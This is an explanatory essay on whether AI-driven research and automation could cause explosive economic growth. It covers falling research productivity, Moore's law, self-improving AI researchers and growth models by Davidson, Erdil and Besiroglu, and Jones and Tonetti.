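Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or nearly 7 percent a year, while chips kept improving at the same percentage rate. Each unit of effort therefore produced an eighteenth as much percentage growth in 2014 as in 1971. Depending on which research is counted, the industry-wide increase ranges from 8-fold on the narrowest count to 26-fold on the broadest. Intel's budget alone would give 347-fold, but only because Intel did just 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. The true increase was smaller if the study missed many early firms that later disappeared, but if Moore's law has slowed, research productivity fell more than the study estimated.

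Research productivity has also fallen in other fields, by about 5 percent a year for crop yields and 3.5 percent for new drugs. The study also followed 469 American companies over three decades, using sales growth as a rough measure of their ideas, and found that research productivity rose at only 12 percent of them. In cancer research, however, the years of life saved per publication rose until the mid-1980s before they fell, so ideas may become easier to find for a while in a young field.

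A fall in research productivity within every field would not matter much if new fields kept opening, as steam, electricity and semiconductors once did. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for the whole American economy. Research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, yet total factor productivity now grows more slowly than it did then. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving every 13 years. Part of the decline may have other causes, such as companies doing research mainly to protect their market position, but such causes can't easily explain a 41-fold fall.

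Whether progress is getting harder depends on the units, however. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that chips have become about 32 million times as dense, so it should be no surprise that going from 32 million to 64 million takes 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two. Measured in transistors rather than percentages, researchers have become far more productive. Over the study's 43 years, transistor counts rose about 3-million-fold and effort 18-fold, so a unit of effort added some 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971. The study acknowledges that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentages are the right unit for forecasting economic growth, since a growth rate is a percentage, but the choice of units explains how the same figures can support very different conclusions.

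### Why chips differ from the rest of the economy

In the research equation, β is the fall in research productivity divided by the growth in technology. Research productivity fell a little faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, but chips improved much more, so their β is lower.

| | Chips, 1971–2014 | American economy, 1930–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of technology per year | 35% | about 1.5% |
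| Growth of research effort per year | about 7% | 4.3% |
| Fall in research productivity per year | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| β | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| r = 1/β | about 5 | about 0.3 |
| Eventual gain from doubling research effort | 32-fold | 23% |

Bloom and colleagues report β but not r, so the last two rows are calculated from their figures. We can check them by dividing the growth of technology by the growth of effort, which gives 35 / 7 = 5 for chips and 1.5 / 4.3 = 0.35 for the economy. The economy's figure is slightly more than 1 / 3.4 because productivity growth slowed over the period. The ratio does not depend on how much researchers duplicate one another's work, because a lower λ would lower β in proportion and leave r at 5 for chips.

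Returns to research have been far higher for chips than for almost anything else. Research productivity fell so fast in this field because chips went through more than twenty doublings. Those doublings happened because demand for computing made it worthwhile to keep hiring more researchers.

### Researchers who run on the chips they improve

The research behind Moore's law took place at the speed of human thought. Suppose instead that the researchers are programs running on the chips they improve, and that chpip speed doubles after every two years' worth of research. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then run twice as fast, so they finish the second doubling in one year. The third takes six months and the fourth takes three. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … approaches 4, so speed would become infinite after four years.

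Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published an argument of this kind in 1985. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky put it in roughly these terms in 1996, counting in "subjective" years, the years of thinking that the programs experience. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers analysed it as a "speed explosion". Mathematically, it is the hyperbolic growth that some researchers see in world output, with B equal to 1. If the programs moved to better chips continuously rather than only after each doubling, the formula for hyperbolic growth would give 2.9 years instead of 4. The argument is that Moore's law kept a steady pace by the calendar only because people did the research, and that the pace would change if the programs did it instead.

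The simple version assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Bloom and colleagues, whose work is the best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find, found that each doubling takes more work than the last. With β at 0.2, the increase is a factor of 2^0.2 = 1.15. But programs that run twice as fast still finish the next doubling in 1.15 / 2 = 0.57 of the time. The series becomes 2 + 1.15 + 0.66 + 0.38 + …, which sums to 4.7 years, so the explosion would come about eight months later than in the simple version.

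With the β of the whole economy, the loop slows down instead. Each doubling of technology would take 2^3.4 = 10.6 times as much work as the one before, so researchers working twice as fast would need more than five times as long to finish it. The loop accelerates only if r is above 1, meaning that doubling research effort more than doubles the technology that supplies the effort. r is well above 1 for chips but well below 1 for the whole economy.

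Thorstad draws a different conclusion from the same study. He argues that diminishing returns come from the problem, not the researcher, so artificial researchers would face them too, and that even a slow decline in returns would add up to a very large one over many cycles of self-improvement. The first point is sound, but in the second he leaves out that the researchers' speed would compound as well. After 20 doublings, each doubling would take 16 times as much work, but the artificial researchers would be a million times as fast.

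Thorstad also criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who assumed in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant research effort. That assumption implies that an AI that improved itself would grow hyperbolically. Thorstad is right that effort rose 18-fold, but that is small beside a 3-million-fold gain in transistors. Correcting the mistake lowers the exponent B from 1 to 0.8, and growth is still hyperbolic at that value.

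Thorstad also makes a stronger objection, that Bostrom's argument concerns intelligence, and more hardware need not bring a proportional rise in intelligence. Transistor counts have grown 33-million-fold since 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they seem, because ratings in both games are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one at any level of play, so a steady rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Still, doubling an AI system's computing power clearly does not make it twice as good at everything.

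The subjective-time argument avoids most of this problem, because it needs faster or more numerous researchers, not more intelligent ones. But clock speeds stopped rising twenty years ago, so better chips would mostly provide more researchers working in parallel, who partly duplicate one another's work. If doubling their number raised output by only 41 percent (λ = 0.5), the sum would be 8.3 years instead of 4.7, which is still short enough to take the argument seriously.

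### Factories and experiments

The loop's main limitation is its assumption that computing can replace researchers one for one. Bloom and colleagues report 18 times as many "effective researchers", by which they mean a research budget that could hire that many people. That budget also paid for equipment and materials, and much of it went on laboratories and trial runs. A faster program can design a new transistor sooner, but someone still has to make it, test it and diagnose any failures.

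Thorstad illustrates the general point with an example about algorithms. If nine tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the other tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. The table applies this to chips. In the last column, half of the original two years is factory and laboratory work that faster programs do not shorten. Both this work and the thinking grow by 15 percent with each doubling.

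| Doubling | Same work each time (years) | 15% more work each time (years) | 15% more work, half of it in factories at first (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2nd | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.72 |
| 3rd | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1.65 |
| 4th | 0.25 | 0.38 | 1.71 |
| 5th | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.85 |
| 6th | 0.06 | 0.13 | 2.06 |
| All six | 3.9 | 4.5 | 11.0 |

With factory work included, progress speeds up slightly for two doublings and then slows down. By the sixth doubling, the thinking takes about three weeks and the factory work takes two years.

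This example assumes that thinking cannot replace experiments at all, which is probably too strict. Better simulations might reduce the number of trial runs, and robots might do the remaining ones faster. Because r is so high for chips, even limited substitution would be enough to make the loop accelerate. Suppose that 10 percent more computing raised effective research effort by only 3 percent. With r at 5, this would improve chips by 15 percent, more than the original 10. So the disagreement is about whether thought can replace experiments to some extent at every stage, or whether a fixed amount of slow physical work always remains. The record of Moore's law provides very little evidence on this, because human thought and factory work grew together throughout it.

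The economist Robin Hanson, whose own work suggests that a much faster mode of growth could follow the industrial one, raised a different objection when he debated Yudkowsky in 2008. He argued that progress consists mostly of many small innovations scattered across a large economy, so a single machine or project that improves itself would not outrun everyone else. Chip-making fits this description. It depends on lenses, lasers, pure chemicals and measuring instruments from hundreds of specialised suppliers, and a feedback loop in chip design would soon be held up by them. Hanson's objection applies to runaway improvement inside one laboratory, but it does not rule out faster growth in an economy where all the suppliers use AI.

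Economic growth could accelerate without a feedback loop. If chips kept improving by 35 percent a year and computing replaced researchers one for one in every field, research effort would grow by 35 percent a year instead of 4 percent. Even with r at only 0.3, total factor productivity would eventually grow by about 10 percent a year, compared with 1 or 2 percent now. Economic growth therefore depends less on whether Moore's law speeds up than on whether computing can do all of a researcher's job, including experiments. If it can do only part of the job, the rest limits the gain, as the factories do in the table.

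### Slower hardware and physical limits

Both calculations assume that chips can keep improving, which Vinding doubts. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, he points to the ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The speed of the 500th machine grew exponentially from the early 1990s until 2010, then fell behind that trend. The speed of the top machine and the combined speed of all 500 also grew exponentially, but fell behind from about 2013. By 2021, when he wrote, all 500 machines together were slower than the old trend implied for the fastest one alone.

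Newer rankings confirm the slowdown. The speed of the fastest supercomputer grew by about 94 percent a year between June 1993 and June 2013, but by only about 38 percent a year from then until November 2025. Some of this slowdown reflects spending rather than technology, since a supercomputer's speed also depends on how many chips a government will pay for.

Progress slows as chips get denser, because they need more power in the same area and are harder to cool, and because the cost of a new chip factory has risen into the billions of dollars. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms across. If engineers could shrink them to a single atom, a flat chip would hold a hundred times as many, which is fewer than seven doublings. The real room for improvement is larger, because a transistor with its contacts is much wider than its narrowest part, and because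 engineers can stack layers. But if the subjective-time loop started, it would use up seven doublings in less than five years, so it could produce a burst of progress and still end far short of infinite progress.

Speed levelled off and costs rose, but growth in transistor counts, the measure Moore wrote about, had not slowed much by 2022. The chip with 114 billion transistors, Apple's M1 Ultra, joins two pieces of silicon, and counting only one of them changes the doubling time since 1972 from 2.0 to 2.1 years. Forecasters who disagree about whether Moore's law has ended are often talking about different measures.

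### Growth through spending and better algorithms

The usual reply to Vinding is that AI does not depend on better chips alone, because companies can also buy more chips and write more efficient programs. He anticipated part of this reply in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs grew very fast between 2012 and 2018, but he said that this growth appeared to have stopped and had been unsustainable anyway. DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, lost 572 million dollars in 2018.

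This turned out to be wrong. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4 in 2025. That is a 1,600-fold increase in five years, or more than fourfold a year. A loss of 572 million dollars, which looked alarming in 2021, is small compared with what AI companies now spend on computers. The official supercomputer ranking omits most of this growth because AI companies rarely enter their machines, and it measures performance on high-precision arithmetic, which AI hardly uses.

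Epoch AI also estimates that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips in each machine and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. But the newer chips were more expensive, and hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year. Performance per dollar therefore improved only about 1.3-fold a year, doubling about every 2.6 years, which is slower than the rate Kurzweil gave for 1950. Vinding was right that hardware was not accelerating, but he underestimated how much companies would pay for it.

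Better algorithms have contributed at least as much. In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. A single example is weak evidence of a general trend, especially when someone has picked it to make a point. But Epoch AI estimates that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, much faster than hardware improved. Vinding answers that software has tended to advance only as fast as hardware allowed. That may well be true of AI too, since researchers need large computers to discover which new methods work. If so, slower growth in computing power would also slow progress in algorithms.

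Spending cannot keep rising at this pace for long. The hardware for the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025 cost about 7 billion dollars. If that cost kept rising 1.9-fold a year, a single machine would cost 7 trillion dollars within eleven years, more than 6 percent of today's world output. Well before then, either AI would have to add enough to the economy to pay for such machines, or computing power would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper.

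## Growth theory on replacing workers with machines

Spending on AI computers can keep rising at its present pace only if AI soon adds a lot to total output. Economists can't tell from the historical record whether that is possible, because no economy has ever run without human workers, but they can use growth theory to work it out. They built their models to explain steady growth in output per person of about 2 percent a year. If machines can do whatever workers do, however, most of the same models predict growth that is much faster or keeps speeding up.

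### Why investment alone runs out

A production function is a formula for how much an economy makes from its inputs. A common textbook version is

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here Y is output, A is technology, K is capital and L is the number of workers. The exponents match the shares of income that go to capital and labour. Doubling both capital and workers doubles output, because a second set of identical factories and staff would make as much as the first. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23 percent (2^0.3 = 1.23). In Davidson's example, handing out more laptops eventually adds nothing because nobody is left to use them.

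If an economy saves and invests a share s of its output, and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, then

growth of capital = s × Y/K − δ

Suppose saving is 25 percent of output, depreciation is 5 percent a year and capital is worth three years of output, as is roughly true now. Capital then grows by 0.25/3 − 0.05, or 3.3 percent a year. With technology and the workforce fixed, output grows more slowly than capital, so output per unit of capital falls and growth slows. Growth stops when capital reaches five years of output, because replacing worn-out equipment then takes all the saving. By then capital has doubled, but output has risen by only 24 percent.

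Doubling the saving rate would eventually make output 35 percent higher than it otherwise would be, but wouldn't make it grow faster in the long run. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model that includes research, where population growth ultimately drives long-run growth and saving mainly determines the level of output.

### When machines do all the work

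Now suppose that machines can do every job. A new factory comes with its own artificial workforce, so capital no longer runs into a shortage of people. Output is proportional to capital:

Y = a × K

growth of output = s × a − δ

The number a is how much output a dollar of capital produces in a year. If capital is still worth three years of output, a is one third and growth is 3.3 percent a year, about as fast as the world economy grows today. If capital is worth one year of output, a is 1 and growth is 20 percent.

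Full automation is not enough for explosive growth. At today's ratio of capital to output, it would sustain growth of only about 3 percent a year without more people or better technology. Machines would also have to repay their cost quickly. To reach 30 percent growth with the same saving and depreciation rates, capital would have to produce 1.4 times its value every year.

Automation might itself raise a, since cheap artificial workers would let existing buildings and equipment produce more. To estimate the size of this effect, Erdil and Besiroglu divide capital into ordinary capital and artificial workers, which cost c dollars each to build, and fit the production function to the American economy of 2019. In the most productive mix, 70 percent of capital goes into artificial workers and a dollar of capital produces about 1,262 / c^0.7 dollars a year. The table applies their formula with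 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation.

| Cost of one artificial worker | Capital, in years of output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 dollars | 3.3 | 2.5% |
| 50,000 dollars | 1.5 | 11% |
| 27,000 dollars | 1.0 | 20% |
| 15,000 dollars | 0.7 | 33% |

Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate is 15,000 dollars, based on the price of AI chips in 2023 and the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. Carlsmith's higher estimate, 10^16, would raise the cost to 150,000 dollars, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would then be unlikely at current prices. But they expect hardware prices to halve about every 2.5 years, which would bring the cost back down to 15,000 dollars in a little over eight years.

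The calculation assumes that AI software can use computing power as efficiently as a brain does, which nobody has shown. It also leaves out any rise in chip prices as demand grows, and the cost of robot bodies, although a single industrial welding robot can cost around 100,000 dollars.

Depreciation also has a large effect on growth. Erdil and Besiroglu mostly neglect it, though they note that a saving rate of 40 percent would offset losses of 30 percent a year. They assume elsewhere that a chip runs for three years. If artificial workers lose a third of their value each year, growth in the last row falls from 33 to 13 percent. Growth would return to 33 percent if their cost fell to about 8,000 dollars, which would take a little over two years at the assumed rate of price decline. The growth rate therefore depends mostly on the price of an artificial worker, which the economic model can't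 predict.

### When machines also do the research

The analysis so far has held technology fixed. In the research equation, a lasting 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises technology by r percent. If machines do the research, an economy can increase research effort by spending more of its output on machines.

Let d be the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1 percent more of every accumulable input used in production. Suppose output rises by 1 percent and the shares going to machines and research stay the same. The extra machines eventually raise output by d percent, and the extra research raises it by about r percent. If r + d is greater than 1, each increase leads to a larger one, and growth accelerates. If r + d is less than 1, each increase is smaller than the last, and growth fades unless something else, such as a rising population, keeps adding to it.

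The table uses an r of 0.32, which Erdil and Besiroglu take from the work of Bloom and colleagues on the American economy.

| Who does the work | Production (d) | Research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People produce and do research | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| People produce, machines do research | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Machines produce, people do research | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Machines produce and do research | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 |

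When people do the research, the second column is zero because extra output doesn't create extra researchers. Automating research alone would speed up growth temporarily, but the sum stays below 1. AI research may be an exception because better software directly enlarges the artificial workforce. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyzes this case. When machines do both kinds of work, growth accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find, and d could be as low as 0.68.

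Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* explains that copying every factory and worker already roughly doubles output, so research only has to add a little more.

The acceleration can still take a long time. Suppose full automation begins with capital worth three years of output and technology growing by 1 percent a year, and that researchers don't duplicate one another's work. With saving and depreciation as before, output grows by about 4 percent a year at first, 8 percent after 25 years and 30 percent after just over 50 years. If human researchers instead kept technology growing at 1 percent, reaching 30 percent would take about 130 years. But if capital is worth only one year of output at the start, automated research brings growth to 30 percent within seven years. For forecasts of the next few decades, how quickly machines produce output worth their cost matters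 even more than whether the loop accelerates.

Some economists object that a model in which output becomes infinite must be wrong. Davidson replies that every model applies only within limits, and that this one would fail before output became infinite. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't settle whether the model would fail before growth reached 30 percent.

### Output, people and ideas

People were once an accumulable input themselves. When most families lived close to subsistence, a larger harvest kept more children alive, and those children grew up to work and sometimes to invent better tools and crops, which increased the harvest again. Davidson describes this as a feedback loop between ideas, output and population. The supply of land was fixed, so d was below 1, but research could still bring the sum of d and r above 1. If d was 0.75, for example, and r was the same as today, the sum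 was 1.07, just enough for a very slow acceleration.

The loop broke down from about 1880, when birth rates in the richer countries fell even though incomes were rising. Extra output still added capital and made people richer and better educated, but it no longer increased the number of workers, so growth stopped accelerating. Artificial workers could restore the loop, because an economy could use extra output to make more of them, and some would do research.

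This account explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. It also gives a reason to treat AI differently from electricity or computers, neither of which made it possible to accumulate labour the way we accumulate capital. However, the acceleration might have ended because ideas became harder to find more quickly in the twentieth century, in which case it would have ended even if families had stayed large. Davidson finds that, in several growth models, a population that kept rising with output would have overcome the growing difficulty of research, and falling birth rates would have ended the acceleration even if research had stayed easier. These results support his explanation only as far as the models are right.

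Davidson also looks for theories that explain why growth has been steady. Without an outside source of growth, the growth rate stays constant only if r + d is exactly 1, and there is usually no reason for it to be. The most common solution is to assume that a steadily growing population drives growth. Davidson gives about 75 percent weight to these models, which imply that growth will slow as population growth slows, unless AI replaces researchers.

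The economist Pietro Peretto proposed another solution in 2020. In his model, research would make growth accelerate, but new firms keep appearing and spread research spending more thinly. Market competition creates just enough firms to hold growth steady. A force like this could keep frontier growth near 2 percent whatever happened to the supply of workers. But Davidson points out that in the model the number of firms grows faster than the population, while many real industries have become more concentrated. The model also implies that output would become infinite if governments banned new firms. These are good reasons to doubt this model, though some other stabilising force might exist.

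### Davidson's 30 percent

Davidson's 2021 report makes three arguments that explosive growth is possible this century. The first is that the feedback loop between output and ideas could start again with AI in place of people. The second is that a wide range of models built to explain modern growth also predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour. The third is that growth has risen greatly before, for reasons economists don't fully understand, so even a forecaster who distrusts every theory shouldn't rule out another rise.

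He then estimates the probability of a period of more than ten years, beginning before 2100, in which world output per person grows by over 30 percent a year. He gives a 45 percent chance that someone will develop a "virtual worker" by 2080, meaning AI that can do any job a highly skilled person can do remotely. If that happens, he thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the economy would tend towards explosive growth, mainly because he puts about 80 percent weight on theories in which new ideas drive growth. He also allows a 25 percent chance that an unforeseen bottleneck would prevent explosive growth.

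The chance of an explosion given a virtual worker is therefore 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. Multiplying by 0.45 gives 27 percent. He then adds a small chance of an explosion without such AI and rounds the total to 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this figure as conditional on advanced AI, but it is his overall estimate. He gives a higher probability, about 40 percent, to growth of less than 1.5 percent a year.

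Davidson says that on another day he might have put the probability of explosive growth at 15 percent or 60, and the report's conclusion claims only that it is above 10 percent. His estimate for bottlenecks is the least certain, since he did very little research on it. He also assumes that a virtual worker would soon lead to capable robots, but doesn't explain why in the report. His 45 percent for a virtual worker by 2080 dates from 2021. A reader who now puts that at 80 percent and accepts his other numbers gets 48 percent for explosive growth.

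### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

Erdil and Besiroglu also make three arguments for explosive growth. They regard one, increasing returns (when r + d exceeds 1), as moderately strong evidence. They are more cautious about another, the rapid growth of an artificial workforce, because the calculation leaves so much out, but they think it shows that explosive growth is possible even without new technology.

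Their third and weakest argument is that rapid automation could cause a temporary surge in growth. If machines took over 90 percent of tasks and people moved into the remaining 10 percent, output could rise a hundredfold under fairly ordinary assumptions about how well one task can substitute for another. That would mean growth of 58 percent a year if it took ten years, but only 17 percent a year if it took thirty. The argument also assumes almost unlimited machine work in the automated tasks. If AI could add only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

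They then rate nine objections by the chance that each would prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Part of their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% | Britain tried to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad and failed |
| Fixed inputs such as land and energy | 10–33% | Use of both could grow about a hundredfold |
| Slow automation | 10–33% | Automating the last tasks brings the largest gains |
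| AI that people cannot control or rely on | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter |
| Official statistics that miss the growth | 10–33% | Free online content added little to past growth |
| Research that is harder than expected | 1–10% | Artificial workers could multiply anyway |
| A preference for human work | 1–10% | Output could still rise at least eightfold |
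| No acceleration from earlier technologies | 1–10% | Those technologies did not make labour accumulable |
| Physical limits | 1–10% | The economy is still far from them |

A hundredfold increase would leave room for about 17 years of growth at 30 percent a year. So this reply to the objection about land and energy shows that these inputs need not prevent such growth from starting, but not that it could last.

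They accept that a typical new technology is very unlikely to accelerate growth, and say that even fusion power would probably not do so. They think AI that could do most human work is different because investment could then increase the supply of labour, as it does with capital. Under nearly every standard growth model, such a technology has a substantial chance of causing explosive growth, and they think this outweighs the historical record.

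The distinction between AI and earlier technologies is convincing, but the reply isn't independent of the growth models. Someone who doubts that those models still work at 30 percent growth, far beyond anything economists have observed, has the same reason to doubt the reply. Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate a less favourable base rate. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the farming era, and one new bottleneck, slower population growth, has appeared in that time. A rule like Laplace's gives a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth becomes ten times as fast. They think the true chance is much lower, because they can't find an input scarce enough to become a bottleneck.

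Several modest risks can add up. If each objection had the middle probability of its range and all nine were independent, the chance that none prevented explosive growth would be only about 24 percent. With the lowest probabilities, it would be 57 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are correlated, because very capable AI would help people get around many bottlenecks at once. That is reasonable, but their final estimate depends heavily on this correlation.

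They also state that estimate in different ways. In the introduction, they give about even odds that both widespread automation and explosive growth will happen this century. In the discussion, they give about even odds of explosive growth if AI can do most or all human tasks this century. Both can be true only if AI is close to certain to reach that level this century. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, their summary for general readers, puts the odds of automation leading to growth of 30 percent or more at perhaps slightly better than even. The conditional estimate seems the safest to use, because it is the one their arguments directly support.

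### How much work machines must take over

The formula r + d also applies when machines do only part of the work. Suppose they take over the same share x of human work in both production and research. With the production function above, the sum becomes 0.3 + 0.7x + 0.32x, which reaches 1 when x is about 69 percent. Growth could then accelerate even though people still did nearly a third of the work.

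This result is optimistic because the production function makes it fairly easy to substitute one task for another. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) consider an economy in which substitution is harder, and argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". According to Davidson's account of their model, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily. To keep growth higher, machines must continue to take over new tasks or eventually do all of them, and a single essential task that machines could not do would prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the model allows nearly complete automation with only limited growth.

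*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes how machines might keep taking over new tasks. As an economy accumulates data and capital, machines can do more of the work, which increases output further. Even if workers and machines complement each other at any given moment, capital gradually takes over almost all production, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. This could answer Aghion and colleagues, but only if more data and capital can eventually automate the essential tasks too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds a similar constraint within AI research, where progress in some tasks makes the slower ones a growing share of the cost until they determine the overall pace.

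If machines were replacing workers on the scale these models require, the effects should appear in economic data before growth reached 30 percent. Davidson reports that the economist William Nordhaus looked for such effects in American data up to about 2014, using seven tests that covered wages, productivity, the amount and price of capital, and capital's share of income. Five showed no sign that explosive growth was approaching. The other two showed slow movement towards it, and it would arrive around 2100 if those trends continued. This evidence made Davidson sceptical in 2021 of explosive growth within two decades.

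Nordhaus's data end long before the recent advances in AI. Workers now receive 53 percent of American business output, a record low. This low share fits the theory but could have other causes, and it is still far above what it would be in an economy where machines did most of the work.

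## Why past automation did not raise the growth rate

People have been handing work to machines for two centuries. One combine harvester replaced dozens of farm workers, and software and simple robots now do most of what typists and lift operators once did. Yet American income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year, when growth should have risen if replacing workers with machines speeds it up.

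The usual explanation is that production needs many different tasks, and progress in some of them cannot make up for a lack of progress in the others. Michael Kremer built a model of this idea, named after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (Conversable Economist, 2026). A better engine would not have saved the shuttle, because the seals would still have failed. Similarly, the tasks that have not improved are an economy's weak links, and they limit output however well machines do everything else.

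### When part of the work becomes free

How tight the limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far people switch from one task or product to another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is 1, people respond to a price cut by buying just enough more of the product to keep its share of spending unchanged. If it is between 0 and 1, they buy more, but not enough to keep that share from falling. At zero, they use everything in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels whatever wheels cost.

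The elasticity of substitution between computers and other inputs seems to be below 1. Although computing power has become vastly cheaper, Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of American business income rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share s of all spending, and its price falls to a fraction p of today's. With an elasticity of σ below 1, the cost of producing one unit of output becomes

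cost = [s × p^(1−σ) + (1 − s)]^(1/(1−σ))

If the tasks become free, p is zero and the cost falls to (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ)). The economy has the same workers and machines, so output rises in inverse proportion to the cost. Output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s) when tasks cannot replace one another (σ = 0), and by 1/(1 − s)² when the elasticity is one half (σ = 1/2).

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. If it became free, output would rise once, by 2 to 4 percent. If half of all tasks became free, output would rise to between two and four times its present level. If that increase were spread over ten years, output would grow by 7 to 15 percent a year.

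This arithmetic describes an imaginary economy and does not estimate what AI will do, but it shows a mistake on each side of the argument. Even a huge improvement in a small part of the economy adds very little to total output, so coding agents alone cannot bring explosive growth. Weak links limit how far output can rise, but they do not rule out double-digit growth, even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, because the growth rate also depends on how many years the rise takes.

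The result also depends on what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did half of all labour's work, or a third of the economy, infinitely well, output would rise by just under 20 percent with an elasticity of 0.3. Their formula leaves the displaced workers and their equipment idle. If these moved to the remaining tasks, the gain would be 78 percent. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth in the first years, while people are still looking for other work, and the higher one later.

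Growth from machines getting cheaper at a fixed set of tasks also fades. In the table, half of all spending goes on tasks for which the cost of using machines falls tenfold every decade, and the elasticity is one half.

| Decade | Average growth per year | Share of spending on the improving tasks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8.7% | 24% |
| 2nd | 3.7% | 9% |
| 3rd | 1.3% | 3% |
| 4th | 0.4% | 1% |

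The machines improve just as fast in the fourth decade as in the first, but by then almost all spending goes to the tasks that have not improved. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Growth stays steady only if machines keep taking over new tasks.

### How much automation fast growth requires

The formula also gives the share of today's spending that would have to become free within ten years to produce a given growth rate. In the table, we assume that everything else adds 2 percent a year, as it does now.

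| Average growth over ten years | Elasticity of one half | No substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 4.5% | 11% | 22% |
| 10% | 31% | 53% |
| 15% | 45% | 70% |
| 30% | 70% | 91% |

Moll and Imas doubt that all the conditions will be met soon, and one of them is fast automation across the whole economy. The table gives a rough idea of how fast it would have to be. Even their baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth would require AI to make between a ninth and a fifth of the economy free in a decade. Growth of 10 percent would require between a third and a half.

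The table's assumptions are optimistic in other ways too. No real task becomes free, since even a perfect AI lawyer needs computers and electricity. If AI could do a third of all work, firms would still have to adopt it, displaced workers would have to find other jobs, and somebody would have to build the machines. A forecast of 10 percent growth would be correct only if all of this happened at about the same time.

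The Epoch AI model that Potlogea and Ho worked on gives much more optimistic results. Growth in the model may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and it exceeds 30 percent a year when AI has automated 50 to 70 percent of them. By the arithmetic above, making 30 percent of spending free would supply 20 percent growth for only two to four years. Sustaining that rate for longer would take continued automation or a very rapid build-up of machines. The model is therefore more useful as a warning that growth could surge long before full automation than as evidence that the surge would last.

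### Measuring automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, people and machines can each do any task, and each improves at its own pace. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than a worker would have.

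Growth in total factor productivity then has two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × gap

The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline combines people's own improvement with every other source of productivity growth, such as better products. The official figures already exclude the effect of more schooling. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, Jones and Tonetti get 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, in percentage points a year, with rounding. Machines improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people, and the baseline added roughly nothing.

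Official statistics provide the growth rate and capital's share, but nobody has recorded which tasks machines did in 1950. Jones and Tonetti therefore used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, they took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

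When machines take over a task, the people who used to do it can concentrate on the others. With an elasticity of 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7 percent adds 1.7 / 0.7 = 2.4 percentage points to annual growth in labour's productivity. Measured growth, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, was 2.3 percent. Subtracting automation's 2.4 points from this leaves the baseline of −0.1.

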